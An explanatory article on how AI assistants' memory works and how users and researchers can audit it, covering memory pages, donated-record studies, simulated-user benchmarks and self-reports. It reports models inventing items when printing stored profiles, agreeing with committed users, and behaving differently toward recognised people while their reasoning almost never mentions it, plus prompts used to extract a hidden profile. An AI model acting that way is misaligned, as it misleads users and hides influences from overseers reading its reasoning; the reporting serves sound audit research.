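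Google gave Gemini its own memory summary in November 2026. *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that the summary sorts details into categories such as background, relationships and work, and that users can edit these details and view a history of changes. Google officially offers it only to adults in the United States with a paid plan, although Keverenge found it working on a free account elsewhere.

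*How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you* (Ellis, 2026) describes Gemini's memory summary as showing everything Gemini has stored, including information from connected apps. *Google is upgrading Gemini with Memory summary* (Davies, 2026) calls it a "snapshot view". Neither compares the summary with the chats and emails behind it, so it remains unclear how much the summary leaves out.

In a small experiment, Ellis asked Gemini in Afrikaans to remember that she had two cats, and the fact appeared in the summary in English. The page therefore shows a rewritten version of what the user said, and rewriting can change the meaning. Ellis then asked it to remove the information about the cats. Gemini could no longer give the number of cats, but it retained the fact that she had changed something about cats. On a more sensitive subject, that remaining information could itself be revealing.

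Gemini's connection to other Google products also complicates deletion. Google told users in March 2026 that removing a fact requires both deleting every chat that contains it and disconnecting the app it came from. Otherwise, Gemini might find the fact again in the app or in a past chat. If the fact came from an email, deleting that email may take days to affect Gemini.

The same help page describes a "Try without personalization" option, which has Gemini answer the same request again without the user's information. If the second answer recommends different hotels, the user's data may have influenced the first, but language models often give different answers to the same request anyway.

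Google is also working on a separate list of text and images that users have explicitly asked Gemini to remember, according to *Google is building a home for everything you've asked Gemini to remember* (Oberoi, 2026). The list did not yet fully work in October 2026. It would make it easier to tell what a user asked Gemini to keep from what Gemini picked up by itself.

### The three designs compared

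The table leaves out Microsoft's Copilot and Meta AI. Both companies advertise memory. *A Durable Synthesis of You* (Gaertner, 2026) quotes the head of Microsoft AI promising in April 2025 that Copilot remembers "who you are", and Meta marketing an app "built to get to know you". These statements do not establish what either assistant stores or what its users can inspect.

All dates are in 2026. Where a cell gives no date, the one in the first row applies.

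| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of check | 29 October | 23 November | 11 November |
| What it can draw on | Memories from past chats, saved memories, the chats themselves, custom instructions, files, connected apps | Saved topics; past chats on paid plans | Past chats, saved information, connected apps |
| What the memory page shows | A high-level summary | Individual topics | A summary by category |
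| Is the page complete? | No, according to OpenAI | Yes for saved memory, according to Anthropic | Not established |
| Is retrieval visible as it happens? | Not documented | Yes, for searches of past chats | Not documented |
| Are sources shown? | Sometimes, and perhaps not all | Yes, for searches of past chats | Sometimes, and the label may be wrong (undated help pages) |
| Editing | Correct the summary or a saved memory | Edit or delete each topic | Edit the summary or type an instruction |
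| Removing one fact | Delete it from the summary, saved memories, chats, files and apps | Delete the topic and the chat | Delete the chats and disconnect the app (14 March) |
| Export | Chat history (30 April) | Chats and memory entries | Gemini data (25 November) |

Of the three memory pages, Claude's covers its memory store most completely, if Anthropic's description is correct. None of the pages covers beliefs that the language model forms while it answers. Almost every entry in the table comes from the provider's own account of its product or a journalist's brief test of it, so independent studies of what the stores contain are needed to check them.

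### Moving a profile to another assistant

Import features give users another view of what an assistant remembers. In *Make the switch*, Sanglaji (2026) announced in March that Gemini could import memories from other assistants. The user copies a prompt from Gemini, pastes it into the old assistant, and pastes the reply back into Gemini, which saves the details. Google at first excluded the European Economic Area, Switzerland and Britain, but later announced the feature for British users in *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*.

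Claude has a similar feature. Using a prompt that Anthropic provides, the user asks the old assistant to list every stored memory and everything it has learned from past conversations, with dates and in the user's own words where possible. The user also tells it not to summarize, and finally asks whether the list is complete. An auditor would ask for much the same, but the reply may not fully match what the assistant holds.

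Claude then extracts what it identifies as key information from the list imported from the previous assistant and saves it as new entries. Anthropic warns that Claude may drop personal details unrelated to work and may not always incorporate what the user imports. The resulting profile has therefore passed through two language models, either of which could have changed it.

The transfer can also hide where a conclusion came from. Suppose ChatGPT had wrongly inferred from Alice's emails that she has a chronic illness. Its reply would state this without including the emails, and Alice would paste the statement into Gemini herself. Gemini could then easily treat ChatGPT's guess as something Alice had said. Gaertner makes a related objection to Google's demonstration, in which the pasted text describes itself as "a durable synthesis" of a person's memories. Gaertner points out that software assembled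 this synthesis from remarks scattered over months of chats, and that it records "less what you said than what a system decided you meant".

However, the user can read the whole profile before passing it on, and can correct it or delete parts. Few other features show users a profile when they have a reason to read it.

Gemini can also import complete chat histories, as a compressed file of up to 5 gigabytes. This preserves the evidence as well as the conclusions, but it also lets Gemini draw new conclusions from years of conversations with a competing assistant. Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* says the company uses imported chats to improve its services, including by training AI models.

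### Readable summaries or traceable records

OpenAI argues that a summary lets people take in the highlights quickly and ask ChatGPT about anything they want to explore further. Keverenge likewise prefers Gemini's categories to a long list of disconnected facts. Someone who has used an assistant every day for two years may have given it thousands of details, and a page listing them all wouldn't protect users if they didn't read it. The page also needs to be current. If a list still places the user in Singapore after they have moved, it records what they once said but is no longer accurate.

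The critics are more concerned with control. Willison wants to know as much as possible about what enters the model's context so he can anticipate how it will affect the answers. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* recommends keeping the new system on, but argues that it is harder to audit than the old list. Users can quickly spot and delete a wrong fact they stated themselves, but a wrong assumption ChatGPT made about them is harder to see and can shape every later answer. Some users want to keep the old list for this reason. Deltarune raised the issue on OpenAI's forum in *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, and someone replied that the summary was not meant to replace the list. Users can still switch back to saved memories where OpenAI offers the option.

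The critics have the better argument about inferences, because users cannot check those from their own memory. But a page could be both readable and traceable if each sentence of its summary linked to the entries and messages behind it, as the software of Monteiro and colleagues does for its inferences. The links would also create a risk, because anyone who got into the account could use them to find the user's most sensitive remarks.

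Keeping memories current can make past answers harder to audit, because the system may overwrite the version of a memory that shaped them. If Alice wants to know why ChatGPT advised her in March against taking a job, she needs to see what it had stored about her then, which today's summary may not show. Gemini's history of changes could meet that need if it keeps the old wording. OpenAI mentions a version history for saved memories on some plans, but not for the summary.

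## What have studies of stored memories found?

Most of the independent evidence about what assistants store comes from ChatGPT records that users downloaded and gave to researchers. This evidence covers the saved memories that ChatGPT kept before the June 2026 version of Dreaming. Researchers have studied what memory systems lose or distort by using simulated users, whose characteristics they know in advance, and by examining an assistant whose internal logs they could read.

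### Finding memories in an export

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* covers 80 ChatGPT users who obtained their records under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. The researchers recruited them through Prolific, a website for paid study participants. Nearly all lived in Europe or the United States, 58 were men, and each had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use.

ChatGPT saved a memory by calling an internal tool named "bio", and the download included these calls among the messages. The researchers searched for the tool's confirmation, "model set context updated", and traced each one back to the message in which ChatGPT had written the memory and the user's message just before it. They found 2,050 entries in 1,058 conversations. Fifteen of the 80 users had none. In the conversations that produced memories, ChatGPT wrote one for about every eleven user messages.

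This method recovers the memories ChatGPT wrote over time, which may differ from those still stored on the day of the download. The same tool also updated and deleted memories, so later entries may have replaced earlier ones. The search would presumably have missed memories that remained after the user deleted the chats that produced them.

### Who decided what to save

ChatGPT wrote 96 per cent of the entries without an explicit request. Only 84 entries followed one. The researchers detected requests by searching the user's message for terms such as "remember", "note that", "save" and "forget". This search could miss requests worded differently, such as "from now on, call me Sam", and requests in languages other than English, which 30 of the 65 users with memories mainly wrote in. It could also count "do you remember the news?" as a request.

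Zaman and Hoque ran a similar test that deals with some of these problems. They took 7,051 memory records from 766 users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan and searched the preceding messages for trigger phrases in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, allowing for misspellings. They still found no request behind 95.36 per cent of the records. Garimella, in *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, found signs of a request for only 0.6 per cent of 12,112 memories. Those memories also come from 766 users, apparently the same people, so the two analyses aren't independent. The figure depends on the method, but in every analysis requests account for fewer than one memory in twenty.

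An unrequested memory is not necessarily an inference. In one test, ChatGPT saved a user's own statement, "I prefer work life balance", without being asked to. OpenAI's documentation said that ChatGPT might save useful details without a request, and the app could show a notice when it did. But Zaman and Hoque found in their own tests that the notice did not always appear.

### How sensitive the entries are

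According to *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, 28 per cent of the entries contained personal data as the GDPR defines it, which broadly means information about an identifiable person. Seven per cent contained data from the law's specially protected categories, such as health and religion. Fifty-four per cent of participants had at least one such entry, and 35 per cent had at least one about health. OpenAI's documentation said the company had trained ChatGPT not to save sensitive information proactively.

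The 28 per cent figure is a rough estimate. OpenAI's model GPT-4o assigned the labels, and two of the researchers checked 100 English entries by hand. They agreed with each other 88 per cent of the time and with GPT-4o 74 per cent of the time on average. The 74 per cent agreement is weak support for the labels, because if 28 per cent of entries did contain personal data, answering "no" for every entry would be right 72 per cent of the time. The agreement rate also doesn't show whether GPT-4o flagged too many entries or too few.

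The finding that 52 per cent of entries held psychological information is better supported, since GPT-4o agreed with the human annotators 93 per cent of the time. But the category covers anything that refers to a person's mental states, including their preferences and goals, so "User prefers concise answers" would count. Desires, which include preferences, appeared in 73 per cent of the psychological entries. Emotions appeared in 14 per cent of them, or about 7 per cent of all entries. Some of the entries about emotions were intimate, such as a note that a user had been feeling lonely despite having friends and family.

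Zaman and Hoque's estimates of how many memory records contain health data vary widely with the labels used. They used Llama-3.3-70B to classify the records and report health disclosures in 41 per cent of them. Most of these disclosures were details such as age or occupation, which their scheme counts when someone gives them as context for a medical question. But Llama also gave 82 per cent of all the records the lowest risk score, which their instructions reserve for text with no personal health data. At least 1,600 records were therefore labelled as health disclosures and also given the lowest risk score. Going by the risk scores, no more than 18 per cent of the records contained health data.

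Garimella used GPT-5 to label memories and found that about 65 per cent held nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a fact about how the user works. Another 84 memories, or 0.7 per cent, fell into a "highly sensitive" group. One of these contained a working database username and password from a student's homework, and another listed six psychiatric and other medicines, most with doses.

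Garimella counted 703 memories that identified a real person other than the user, such as a child, a former partner or a colleague. More than a quarter of users had at least one such memory. A memory page doesn't help these people, because only the account holder can open it.

### Grounded in the conversation, but not necessarily true

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* describes 84 per cent of memories as directly grounded in what the user wrote. The figure is the share of a memory's words that also appear in the comparison text, averaged over entries, so it doesn't mean that 84 per cent of entries were faithful records of what users said. A memory can share most of its words with a text and still contradict it, as "User has diabetes" does with "User does not have diabetes".

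The overlap also depends on the comparison text. It was 47 per cent with the user's latest message alone and 63 per cent with all the user's messages in the conversation. It reached 84 per cent only when the researchers added memories that ChatGPT had written earlier, including those from other conversations. An invented memory could therefore make a later one that repeated it appear grounded.

A second, more informative measure used GPT-4o to rate how well the same broad context supported each memory. It rated 77 per cent as directly stated or paraphrased, 14 per cent as logically inferred, 5 per cent as weakly supported and 4 per cent as unsupported. Two of the researchers rated 50 examples, and their ratings matched GPT-4o's about 94 per cent of the time. Some of the unsupported memories probably came from uploaded files that GPT-4o wasn't given. In one case, ChatGPT saved a user's name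 after the user uploaded a file and asked for a cover letter.

In one weakly supported entry, ChatGPT saved the inference "User likes Nirvana" after a user typed "Give me bands like Nirvana." The guess is reasonable, but the user might have been choosing music for a friend's party.

A memory can be false even if the user stated it directly, for instance if they described their sister's symptoms in the first person to get a simpler answer. Both measures compare the memory with the conversation, and the researchers did not ask participants whether the stored memories were true, so the study provides little evidence about accuracy.

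Garimella also had GPT-5 label each memory as stated or inferred, but published no figures for the split. The best available estimate therefore comes from the 80 users' ratings, in which roughly three-quarters of memories were stated, one in seven were inferred, and the rest were doubtful.

### Risk across a whole profile

A memory store can identify someone even if no single entry does. Garimella gives the example of three memories: the user is from Berlin, is a senior data engineer at the software company SAP, and has a wife called Maria who is expecting their second child. Very few people fit all three descriptions, although many fit each one.

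To estimate this risk, Garimella combined each user's memories for the 577 users who had at least three. GPT-5 rated 83 per cent of them at medium risk of re-identification and 13 people, or 2.3 per cent, at high risk. The high-risk profiles contained combinations such as a name with an address or phone number. Nobody tried to identify these users, so the ratings are GPT-5's judgement of how easy it would be. Garimella calls the analysis a first pass, done in a few hours for less than ten dollars, and warns that the results may not be fully correct. Even so, someone who approves each entry on a memory page separately can miss what the entries reveal together.

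### Attribution Shield

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* also presents a tool, Attribution Shield, that warns users what ChatGPT might save and suggests more impersonal wording. For example, it turns "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?"

The researchers taught three open models to imitate ChatGPT's memory writing, either by training them on about 87 examples from five users or by putting ten examples in the prompt. The best model's predicted memories scored 0.70 for similarity to the real ones, where 1 means they have the same meaning. The researchers then had the models predict a memory for every message, including those from which ChatGPT had saved nothing. The share of memories with sensitive content rose from 28 per cent to between 32 and 35 per cent, which suggests that ChatGPT could have saved more sensitive information than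 it did.

The researchers tested the rewording on about 36 messages. GPT-4o rated 94 per cent of the trained model's rewrites, and all of those from the model with examples in its prompt, as less tied to the user than the originals. Human annotators gave similar verdicts. They also found that ChatGPT's answers remained useful in 87 per cent of cases for the trained model and 91 per cent for the prompted one.

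These results show that the rewrites sound less personal, but ChatGPT might still draw conclusions from them. The judges compared only the wording and did not check what ChatGPT saved afterwards. The Nirvana request contained no self-description either. A person who asks for strategies for quitting cannabis may well want to quit, and ChatGPT could still record that.

### After Dreaming

Researchers cannot repeat these studies in the same way on ChatGPT's new system. Zaman and Hoque write that, to the best of their knowledge, the current export no longer contains memory entries, which researchers used to match each memory with the message behind it. The 96 and 84 per cent figures describe the older saved memories and may not hold for the new ones.

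In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested five assistants (ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini and the companion app Replika) in June and July 2026. They gave the assistants invented personal details and later questioned them. The details were unusual, so a correct answer was unlikely to be a lucky guess. On average, the memory that users could see contained about 20 per cent less than the assistants turned out to hold. After the researchers deleted everything, all five assistants could still produce some of the details, though far fewer. This is independent evidence that memory pages are incomplete, but it cannot show where the missing details were, because an answer could have come from a hidden entry or an old chat.

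### Rebuilding a known user from the store

Donated records show what ChatGPT saved but not what it should have saved, because nobody has a complete and correct description of the people involved. Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026) solved this problem in *MEMAUDIT* by inventing 50 users. Each had a coherent life story and 31 hidden characteristics, which covered skills, knowledge, past events, self-image and preferences about how an assistant should help.

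For each characteristic, a language model wrote an everyday request that might bring it out without naming it. A second model, which was not shown the characteristic, rejected requests that revealed it. Another model then played the user and discussed each request with an assistant for up to 25 turns. The assistant kept its memory across all 31 of a user's requests and started with an empty memory for the next user.

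After the last conversation, an evaluator model saw only the memory store and tried to describe each characteristic. A judge model compared each description with the truth and gave it a score between 0 and 1. Ma and colleagues write the process as a chain:

*u* → *e* → *m* → *û*

Here *u* is the hidden user, *e* the evidence that comes out in conversation, *m* the final memory store and *û* the evaluator's reconstruction. Information can disappear at every arrow. The overall score is the average of the five category averages. For one system, A-Mem, this gives:

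(0.636 + 0.650 + 0.416 + 0.580 + 0.773) / 5 = 0.611

The evaluator first read the whole store, then only the five entries that the system's own search returned for each characteristic. The table compares four memory systems, and its last three columns use those five entries.

| System | What it stores | Whole store | Five entries | Past events | Preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | Every turn, word for word | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.74 |
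| A-Mem | Linked notes that it revises over time | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.72 |
| Mem0 | Short extracted facts | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.74 |
| Mem-T | Several collections, managed by a trained model | 0.13 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.72 |

An assistant with no memory scored zero but still completed 99.9 per cent of the requests, as did nearly all the other assistants. Success at everyday tasks is therefore almost no evidence of what an assistant has stored.

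Mem-T's score of 0.13 reflects a failure of the audit. Its stores averaged 471 items of about 1,000 characters each, and most stores were too large to fit into the evaluator's input. An auditor with complete access to a store may still be unable to examine it all at once.

The full transcript is the most useful comparison because it keeps everything the user says. It scored only 0.62, so the missing 0.38 must come from characteristics that never came up in conversation, or from mistakes by the evaluator and the judge. A-Mem and Mem0 scored only about 0.01 lower, so turning conversations into notes lost little that this evaluator could have used. Limiting the evaluator to five entries found by search lowered the score more, by between 0.07 and 0.14.

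The individual cases show what went missing:

- **The meaning of an event.** A student who felt stupid for not knowing an answer came to accept that it was fine not to know yet. The hidden characteristic was a realization that asking questions is better than pretending. From most of the stores, the evaluator recovered only study tips.
- **A trait behind practical details.** In a dispute over a home repair, a user kept asking for dates, invoices and written agreements. From A-Mem and the transcript, the evaluator concluded that the user valued practical fairness. From Mem0 and Mem-T, it could conclude nothing.
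- **Knowledge that search could not find.** A user planning deliveries knew the local roads well. Three of the stores clearly contained this, but a search for "geographic knowledge" in A-Mem returned notes about the tone of messages to customers.

Some apparent distortions were scoring errors. One user wanted the assistant to correct mistakes firmly. The evaluator described this as "high pushback tolerance" for one system and "low pushback tolerance" for another. The judge marked the first wrong and the second nearly right.

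Ma and colleagues repeated the scoring with four other judge models. The scores changed, but the transcript still scored highest with the whole store, and A-Mem with five entries. It is less certain that the results apply to real people. All the simulated users were American, and Ma and colleagues chose characteristics on which each user had a clear stance, which probably raised the scores. They also tested research systems, so the scores can't be assumed to apply to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

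### What a user can check about a companion's memory

Assistants also make claims about their own memory, such as "I remember" or "I know you". In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026) tested such claims by Lita, a companion they built and ran for about a month on the Slack workspace of nine colleagues. They compared Lita's description of itself with the users' ratings and its internal logs, and classed each claim as supported, contradicted or unresolved.

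Lita kept facts about each user, observations about the user's habits, and notes about how Lita itself was changing. The storage of facts worked as designed. All 253 facts were retained, and users rated "remembered what we talked about before" at an average of 67 per cent of the scale.

Lita was supposed to raise an observation's confidence value each time a similar observation arrived, but every value stayed at its starting point of 0.3. To detect similarity, the software split each sentence at the spaces and looked for at least three shared words. The observations were in Japanese, which doesn't put spaces between words, so the software treated each entry as one long word and never found a match.

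Lita could store only 12 observations per user and was meant to discard the least certain first. Because every confidence score was the same, it discarded the oldest instead, and by the end it had lost 73.6 per cent of the 402 observations it had written. It kept 12 of 61 observations about the person who talked to it most and 10 of 15 about the person who talked to it least. Even so, users rated the claim that Lita "understood my interests" at the midpoint of the scale. Ikeda and Ishikawa class the claim as unresolved because Lita still used the observations that remained.

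Users could check some claims for themselves. For example, Lita described itself as sensitive to sound, and words related to sound appeared in 18 per cent of the messages it sent unprompted, compared with 3.5 per cent of the users' messages. Users could also judge whether Lita had remembered a particular conversation, but not whether it was building up knowledge of them over time. They could ask for a list of what Lita currently remembered, and the list would have looked normal. But it did not show what Ikeda and Ishikawa call "dynamics", such as what Lita had thrown away or whether repeated evidence had strengthened anything.

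The study is small, and all the participants worked at the same company as the researchers. The questionnaires were anonymous, so Ikeda and Ishikawa could not test whether the people whose observations Lita lost were less satisfied. The software fault is certain, because they had the code and complete logs. They recommend that operators report how many memories a system writes, merges and keeps. A provider could publish those totals without revealing anyone's memories.

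### Beliefs that never enter the store

Even a complete store with a full history of changes would leave out the inferences a language model makes while reading. In the home-repair case, the full-transcript store contained requests for dates and invoices, and the evaluator concluded from them that the user valued fairness. An assistant reading the same transcript could draw the same conclusion and use it in its answer without saving it.

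It could also reach the conclusion again the next time, even if the user had deleted a stored entry that said the same thing.

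## Does asking the assistant reveal what it believes?

The simplest audit is to type "What do you know about me?" into the chat, as OpenAI suggests on its help page. This takes no technical skill, but the answer is harder to interpret than it looks.

Suppose Alice asks her assistant what it knows about her health. It might repeat a stored sentence that the system has placed in its context, or it might make a new guess, and Alice could not tell that the guess was new. Neither answer would show whether a belief about her illness is affecting the assistant's advice on jobs or holidays. Repeating text, guessing and explaining its own behaviour are different tasks for a language model, and it may do one well and another badly.

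### The profile ChatGPT printed in 2025

In spring 2025, ChatGPT's settings did not show the profile that the first version of dreaming had built, but users could get ChatGPT to print it. In *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, Willison (2025) used a prompt that named four headings and asked for all the text under them, "Complete and verbatim".

Under "Assistant Response Preferences", ChatGPT described how Willison liked to be answered. Under "Notable Past Conversation Topic Highlights", it summarized months of chats about software and AI's energy use. Under "Helpful User Insights", it described him as an avid birdwatcher based in Half Moon Bay who was especially fond of pelicans. The "User Interaction Metadata" section listed the age of his account, phone model and average message length. It also included a rating of his last 121 messages, with 30 marked as "good interaction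 quality" and 9 as bad.

The security researcher Johann Rehberger had already documented the same text in Embrace The Red's *How ChatGPT Remembers You*, and found two more sections. "Model Set Context" held the saved memories, and "Recent Conversation Content" held what Rehberger had typed in about 40 recent chats, without ChatGPT's replies. Many entries in the profile had a confidence label, but every label was "high", so the labels couldn't be used to tell firm conclusions from weak ones.

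Most of this text was probably real. It included details that ChatGPT could hardly have produced by chance, such as the dimensions of Rehberger's browser window, and Rehberger checked the results on two accounts. The headings in Willison's printout are weaker evidence, because his prompt had supplied them.

The copying was not exact. In one overview, ChatGPT listed "3 memory-wipe events" among the saved memories. There were no such events, and Rehberger thinks ChatGPT inferred them from recent chats about memory. At other times it printed material from later sections as if it were a saved memory. The overview also counted 12 entries under "Helpful User Insights", but Rehberger reports 14. The profile may have changed between the two requests, or ChatGPT may have miscounted. Someone who finds a strange item in such a printout can't tell whether the system had stored it or the model made it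 up while printing.

Rehberger's testing had also become part of the profile. One entry noted that the user "actively probes ChatGPT's memory persistence" for research.

### Asking current assistants

It is unclear whether the 2025 prompt still works. OpenAI replaced that memory system in June 2026, and a model given the old headings could fill them with plausible text even if its context no longer contained them. According to Willison, the 2025 system inserted the profile at the start of every new chat. OpenAI now says that ChatGPT does not search a user's history for every response and looks for context when it is likely to help. A request to print everything might therefore return only what the system retrieved for that request.

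Assistants still answer simpler questions. OpenAI recommends asking them when users want more detail than the summary gives, and Willison (2026) observes in *Quoting claude.com/import-memory* that Anthropic's import feature "is a prompt". When Jarin and colleagues questioned five assistants in mid-2026, the answers included more of the planted details than the visible memories did.

Questions work best when the answer is in the text the model has been given. In September 2025 Willison asked Claude to list its tools, and it named and described two for searching past chats. Its answer matched what another developer had found. But when Willison asked ChatGPT how to opt out of its new memory, it couldn't tell him.

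Some published prompts ask an assistant for its inferences about the user as well as the text it has stored. The Star's newspaper column *4 prompts that can tell you what chatbots really know about you* (July 2026) promised to show readers what ChatGPT and Gemini had "figured out". Reed (2026) reports in *ChatGPT and Gemini Prompt Test Reveals Hidden Personal Clues* that the two assistants inferred income, health and psychology from past chats. A user would most want to find these inferences, but asking for them can also cause the assistant to generate them on the spot.

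### Guesses made because someone asked

A language model can name a user's country without any evidence about it. Choi and colleagues found that their models assumed the United States by default. When they built their training data, they therefore compared two probabilities. The first, *p*(*a*), is how strongly the model's answers assume attribute *a* after it has read a description of the user. The second, *p*<sub>baseline</sub>(*a*), comes from the same request without the description. They kept an example only if the correct attribute was the model's most likely answer and also satisfied:

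*p*(*a*) > *p*<sub>baseline</sub>(*a*) + 0.01

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model in an empty chat gives a 69.5 per cent probability that the user is from the United States, and 70 per cent after a long conversation. Asked directly, it will say that the user is American, but the conversation barely affected that answer. If the probability for Japan rises from 1 to 12 per cent over the same conversation, the model has picked up some evidence for Japan that its answer omits.

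ChatGPT users can make a rough version of this comparison. Before starting a temporary chat, they can choose whether it will use their existing memories. Alice could ask the same question several times in each kind of chat. If the assistant mentions an illness only in the chats that use memories, the idea probably comes from those memories. Temporary chats also don't create or update memories, so her questions would not end up in her profile as Rehberger's did.

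Wording also affects the answer, as with the story request that almost always made Llama models write about a woman. The order of multiple-choice options can matter too, so Choi and colleagues shuffle them several times and average the results. Leaving out an option such as "none of the above" forces the assistant to guess. Output format can also make a difference. When Rehberger had ChatGPT put the whole profile into a separate document, the result was typically less accurate.

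Leading questions can also skew the answer. The British government's AI Security Institute found that models agree more with users who seem committed to a position, and that asking a question instead of stating a belief can produce more balanced answers. "What have I written that suggests anything about my mood?" is therefore a better audit question than "You think I'm depressed, don't you?", and it also asks for evidence the user can check. The assistant may also leave things out to be polite. A friendly answer to "What do you know about me?" would probably not mention that the system had rated nine of the user's messages as bad interactions.

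### Refusals and hedges

A model may decline to guess a user's religion or health, or to discuss its context at all. OpenAI's o3 sometimes refused Rehberger's requests, and he recommended GPT-4o as an alternative. A model that refuses to answer may still hold a belief. In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (2025), researchers used models' activations to recover information the models had refused to state. For stereotypes about the IQ of people in different occupations, the recovered information correlated strongly with the models' choices in comparisons.

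It would help if assistants expressed doubt when they were guessing and confidence when they were not. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested whether language models do this without being asked how sure they are. The models hedged 24.7 per cent of their wrong answers and 11.1 per cent of their right ones, so hedging is only a weak sign of error. Someone shown one wrong answer and one right one, who assumed the hedged answer was wrong and guessed at random when the wording didn't differ, would identify the wrong answer about 56 per cent of the time.

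The same study included questions that lacked information needed to answer them. When the models answered instead of asking for clarification, they stated what they had assumed or pointed out the gap in only 27 of 471 attempts. Similarly, if a user asks for "the capital" and the assistant says "Paris", the answer depends on a belief about the user that the assistant does not mention.

Even when the assistant answers, it may leave out something it has inferred. When Choi and colleagues asked Llama for a user's gender, it was right 56 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for their decoder.

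### Recognizing a user without saying so

In *User awareness in frontier models* (August 2026), Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues reported that language models behave differently with certain people and rarely say so. Most of their experiments used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, which includes the user's email address in the model's context.

They created 280 user identities in four groups of 70: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from outside AI, and invented members of the American public. In the main experiment, each identity came with an email address and a short memory file that gave a name and a job. Claude then did four kinds of task that had nothing to do with who the user was:

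- It chose an action in an ethical dilemma and said how confident it was that it would really act that way.
- It estimated its chance of solving difficult problems without attempting them.
- It graded an assistant's answers.
- It responded to requests that might or might not be harmful.

Every identity received the same items, about 100 per task. The researchers averaged the results for each identity and subtracted the average for the general public. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the grading and Claude Sonnet 5 did the rest.

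With the well-known AI people, Claude's confidence that it would follow through fell by 1.4 percentage points, its estimated chance of solving a problem fell by 1.5 points, and its grades fell by 0.11 points out of 10. These average effects are small, but the effects for some people were much larger. For Amanda Askell, who leads Claude's character training, confidence fell by 5 points, and Claude was 7.3 points less likely to treat borderline requests with suspicion. For the linguist Emily Bender, Claude was 14 points more likely to treat such requests with suspicion. Zhong and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had sought special treatment, and think the behaviour is almost certainly an accident of training.

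They then compared Askell with four invented, ordinary users on 24 models from six families, including GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek. Twenty-two models were less confident with Askell than with the invented users, and the difference was statistically significant for 16 of them. No model was significantly more confident with Askell.

The experiment does not show how common such effects are. The researchers expanded the tasks where a small pilot had found an effect and dropped several where it had not. They chose Askell for the larger comparison because her effect on Claude was among the strongest. When they repeated the study with all 280 identities on GLM-5.2, she ranked 45th. The celebrities from outside AI hardly changed Claude's confidence. The system also gave Claude each user's identity, so the results provide little evidence about how a model treats an ordinary person it takes to be ill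 or poor.

When asked, Claude could often say whom it had recognized. Given a name and job, Sonnet 4.6 answered "What do you know about me?" with specific achievements for 61 to 71 per cent of the famous users, though it sometimes hedged about whether the user was that person. It had learned about those achievements in training, so a direct question can reveal knowledge that a review of the assistant's stored memories would miss.

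### What reasoning text can add

Many current models write out reasoning before they answer, and some products show users this text or a summary of it. The reasoning can contain an unasked remark about the user, such as "the user works on model evaluation", which is less likely to have been prompted by a question.

Zhong and colleagues show that such remarks can be informative. In a separate test, they told Claude that an unknown user tested AI models for misaligned behaviour. For some of the invented users, Claude referred to the user's identity in 25 per cent of its reasoning. The description lowered Claude's confidence by 3.82 points with reasoning on and by 1.70 with it off, so more than half of the effect seems to have come from the reasoning.

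When the model recognized the user, its reasoning almost never mentioned who the user was. Another language model searched the reasoning from 14,066 trials and found such a mention in 118 of them, or 0.84 per cent. When the researchers switched reasoning off, the drop in confidence for well-known people in AI was still at least 80 per cent of its original size. Most of the effect therefore didn't depend on written reasoning, and reading that reasoning could not have revealed it.

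The researchers labelled a sample of the reasoning by hand and estimated that the search had caught 98 per cent of the references, although the true figure could be as low as 74 per cent. But they had only summaries of Claude Sonnet's reasoning, which may have left out some references.

Reasoning that leaves out the user's identity has also become more common. In the comparison across models, the user's identity appeared in 64 per cent of GLM-4.6's reasoning and 30 per cent of Claude Opus 4.5's, but in less than 3 per cent for the latest GPT and Claude models, although the changes in behaviour persisted. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception among the newer models, at 63 per cent.

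The researchers did not test whether a direct question would have done better. They tried 21 follow-up questions, including ones about how honest Claude's answer was and how far an evaluator should trust it, but they never asked whether the user's identity had affected the answer.

### What an answer can establish

If an assistant gives a correct detail that it could not have guessed, the system had access to that detail, even if it is missing from the memory page. This is the most a self-report can establish. A false detail is harder to interpret, because the system may have stored it or the model may have invented it while answering. "I don't know" is weak evidence that the information isn't stored, since the system may have failed to retrieve it. Rehberger got a more informative answer by asking ChatGPT about three distinctive old conversations that he knew had taken place. It could not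 recall any of them, which suggested that it could not search his full history at the time.

An assistant's explanations of its behaviour need a different kind of check. When Willison asked why his picture included an unwanted Half Moon Bay sign, ChatGPT mentioned his earlier visits and the gravel, plants and mural in his photograph. His printed profile did place him in Half Moon Bay, so the first reason is plausible. But ChatGPT gave both reasons after making the picture. To find out which one explained the sign, he would have had to remove the location from ChatGPT's memory, request the picture several more times and see whether the sign still appeared.

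Users may also not know that there is anything to ask about. In *Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot*, Illingworth (2026) describes telling an AI research tool to fetch only peer-reviewed work, then forgetting the instruction. For months the tool left out useful preprints and reports without showing an error. Illingworth recommends asking an assistant to state its rules in its own words, but admits that this question would not have exposed the forgotten rule. Illingworth found the rule by reading the memory file.

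## Can a model's beliefs about its user be read from its activations?

When Alice asks an assistant what it knows about her, the model writes its answer after reading her question. The activations behind its earlier replies existed before she asked, so a researcher who recorded them can look for a belief without prompting the model to form one. This requires access to the network itself. Anyone can get that access for an open model such as Llama, but only the provider and the people it authorizes have it for ChatGPT or Claude.

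Researchers use probes to look for an attribute they have chosen beforehand and decoders to ask about the user in ordinary words.

### How to train a probe

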